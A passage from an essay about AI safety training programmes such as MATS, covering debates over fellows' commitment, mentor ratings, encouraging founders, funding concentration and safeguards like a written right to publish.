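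The acceptance rate is well documented but does not settle the dispute, because a more prestigious programme would reject more people whether or not its applicants cared about the mission. Kidd had no charts ready to support his other claims. Average mentor ratings were flat from cohort 6 to cohort 9, though they may have been lower in earlier cohorts. Coding scores may well have risen, but the better coders in cohort 8 tended to get lower marks for safety knowledge and commitment. That fits Habryka's account, although selection alone could have produced it.

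Habryka offered no survey to support his claim about half the fellows. Someone who had attended both the fourth and eighth cohorts thought that quality had fallen slightly, but remembered more very weak fellows in the fourth. A few fellows in the eighth seemed never to have thought about existential risk, while most were very concerned. Another commenter suggested that the people who had cared about safety for years had attended the first cohorts. MATS could test Habryka's claim by asking every departing fellow to explain the risk in one page and having outsiders mark the pages with the names removed. At ten minutes a page, marking a cohort of 120 would take 20 hours.

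In winter 2023–24, MATS mentors gave the median fellow 8 out of 10 for commitment to reducing AI risk, and 85% of fellows scored at least 6. A 5 meant that the fellow was partly motivated but might switch focus if the work became too inconvenient. A reader objected that many of these mentors worked at laboratories or closely with them, so MATS compared the two groups. Laboratory mentors gave an average of 7.3 and other mentors 8.0. Of the fellows who scored 5 or less, 63% had a laboratory mentor, compared with 27% of the rest. Laboratory mentors may have marked more strictly, or their projects may have attracted less committed people. MATS thought both were probably true, while the reader thought the second much more likely. A second rating from someone outside the fellow's stream would help to distinguish the two explanations.

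Concern about extinction may also be a poor way to judge a researcher. The MATS mentor who found most projects at a poster session shallow cared more about whether fellows badly wanted to understand how intelligence works.

### Founders as an alternative to laboratory jobs

Kidd's answer to the shortage of jobs is to encourage more people to found organisations, which would create jobs outside the laboratories. He reported that applications from fellows were growing 1.8-fold a year and applications from mentors 2.2-fold, while the number of people working in safety research grew only 1.25-fold. Over three years, those rates would multiply applications from fellows by almost six but only double the number of researchers.

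Habryka also wanted more organisations, but only from people who had shown good strategic judgement, preferably by publishing their ideas. He expected most young founders to sell training environments (simulated tasks in which models practise) to laboratories, with little benefit to safety. Kidd knew of two such companies and about 150 organisations that promote safety. Habryka replied that this business had only just become profitable, and offered to bet that many more such companies would appear within two years. Kidd's count supports his view for now, but he compiled it himself, and an organisation that promotes safety may still achieve very little.

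Nanda argued that founders have to make hard research judgements without a mentor and often get no feedback when they are wrong. He recommended founding an organisation only after some experience in the field, or with an experienced partner. Kidd thought that founding, like research, is best learned by doing, and that training and advocacy organisations need less research skill. He claims little credit for the MATS alumni who became founders. He gave each cohort a short talk and invited interested fellows to speak to him, but he expects that most of the founders already had the idea.

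*The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, written by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, which funds both MATS and Constellation, goes further than Kidd. It says that many recent recruits to Anthropic's safety teams, Redwood and METR would have more impact by starting or joining organisations that bring people into the field. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood agreed that people with the ability to do this should strongly consider it, but did not know how many have it. The grantmaker, whose job is to fund such work, admits that it can do harm by empowering people who make the field worse, but personally expects most careful efforts to be very positive.

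### Safeguards and what they cost

Programmes can respond to most of these objections without cutting their ties to laboratories.

| Objection | Safeguard | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| The company may discourage awkward results | A written right to publish | Neither OpenAI's announcement nor Anthropic's latest call includes one |
| One funder shapes the programme | Several sources of money | Coefficient Giving funds both MATS and Constellation |
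| The company chooses the topics | Mentors outside companies | MATS and Astra; a few at Anthropic |
| Prestige attracts uncommitted people | Screening for motivation | MATS asks about motivation; Anthropic asks why applicants chose their research area |
| Laboratories take the best fellows | Support for founders | MATS and Constellation |
| Public bodies lose out | Placement in government institutes | MATS has mentors at the UK institute; Astra has alumni at the UK and US ones |

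Giving fellows a right to publish should do a laboratory little harm, since they know few of its secrets. The laboratory could promise not to block any result obtained from public models, but keep a short review period to check for dangerous details such as a working attack. It would sometimes have to accept embarrassing papers, and might respond by telling fellows less about its plans.

Finding several funders is harder. A cohort of 120 technical fellows at MATS could cost about $8 million in stipends and compute alone (120 × $67,200), and few donors can replace a grant of that size. The capacity-building team at Coefficient Giving gave away over $150 million in 2025, but one critic of Kidd's essay thinks that funder's outlook is already close to Anthropic's. A reader of the grantmaker's essay expects much more money soon from donors connected with Anthropic, which could leave independent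 programmes relying on wealth that came from a laboratory. A programme could reduce that risk by limiting the share of its funding that comes from any one source, but it might then have to admit fewer fellows.

Mentors outside companies widen the choice of topics, though they usually have less computing power and fewer jobs to offer. At MATS they include researchers from the think tanks RAND and GovAI. Kidd says MATS also accepts some mentors to add variety, puts people with differing views on its selection committee and requires committee members to declare conflicts of interest, including close collaborators and romantic partners. One researcher accused MATS of dropping mentors who worked on the hardest problems. Kidd replied that the case concerned two people, and that the committee and feedback from past fellows had informed the decision. The researcher later called the criticism low-effort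 and praised how well MATS is run.

Screening for motivation takes little effort but is easy to get wrong. The fellow who attended two MATS cohorts proposed a test without internet access, with questions such as why training might lead an AI system to seek power. The engineer in Leeds could prepare for that in a weekend, so it would measure knowledge more than commitment. Evidence of past choices, such as a year of evenings spent on safety projects, is harder to fake but favours people with free time. The fellow also suggested that MATS say on its website that AI could kill everyone. This might deter people who only want to improve their CV, but also some capable engineers who would have become concerned during the programme.

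Supporting founders is expensive per person. A commenter in 2024 estimated that three people need about $300,000 for nine months of salaries and compute, which is more than the direct cost of two Anthropic fellows. MATS called that amount low and said many alumni struggled to raise money. It has since added a Founding & Field-Building track and the founder residency, whose regular reviews should limit the cost of bad ideas.

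Placing fellows in government institutes answers Akash's objection most directly, but a programme can't create the posts. Government recruitment is often slow and may exclude foreign nationals, and an engineer who has just given up a salary may be unable to wait. Programmes could assign more fellows to mentors at these institutes and offer extensions to fellows waiting on a government application. At the MATS extension rate of $7,680 a month, a three-month wait would cost about $23,000 in stipend per fellow. Some of those fellows would still not get the job, and others might leave for a laboratory a year later.
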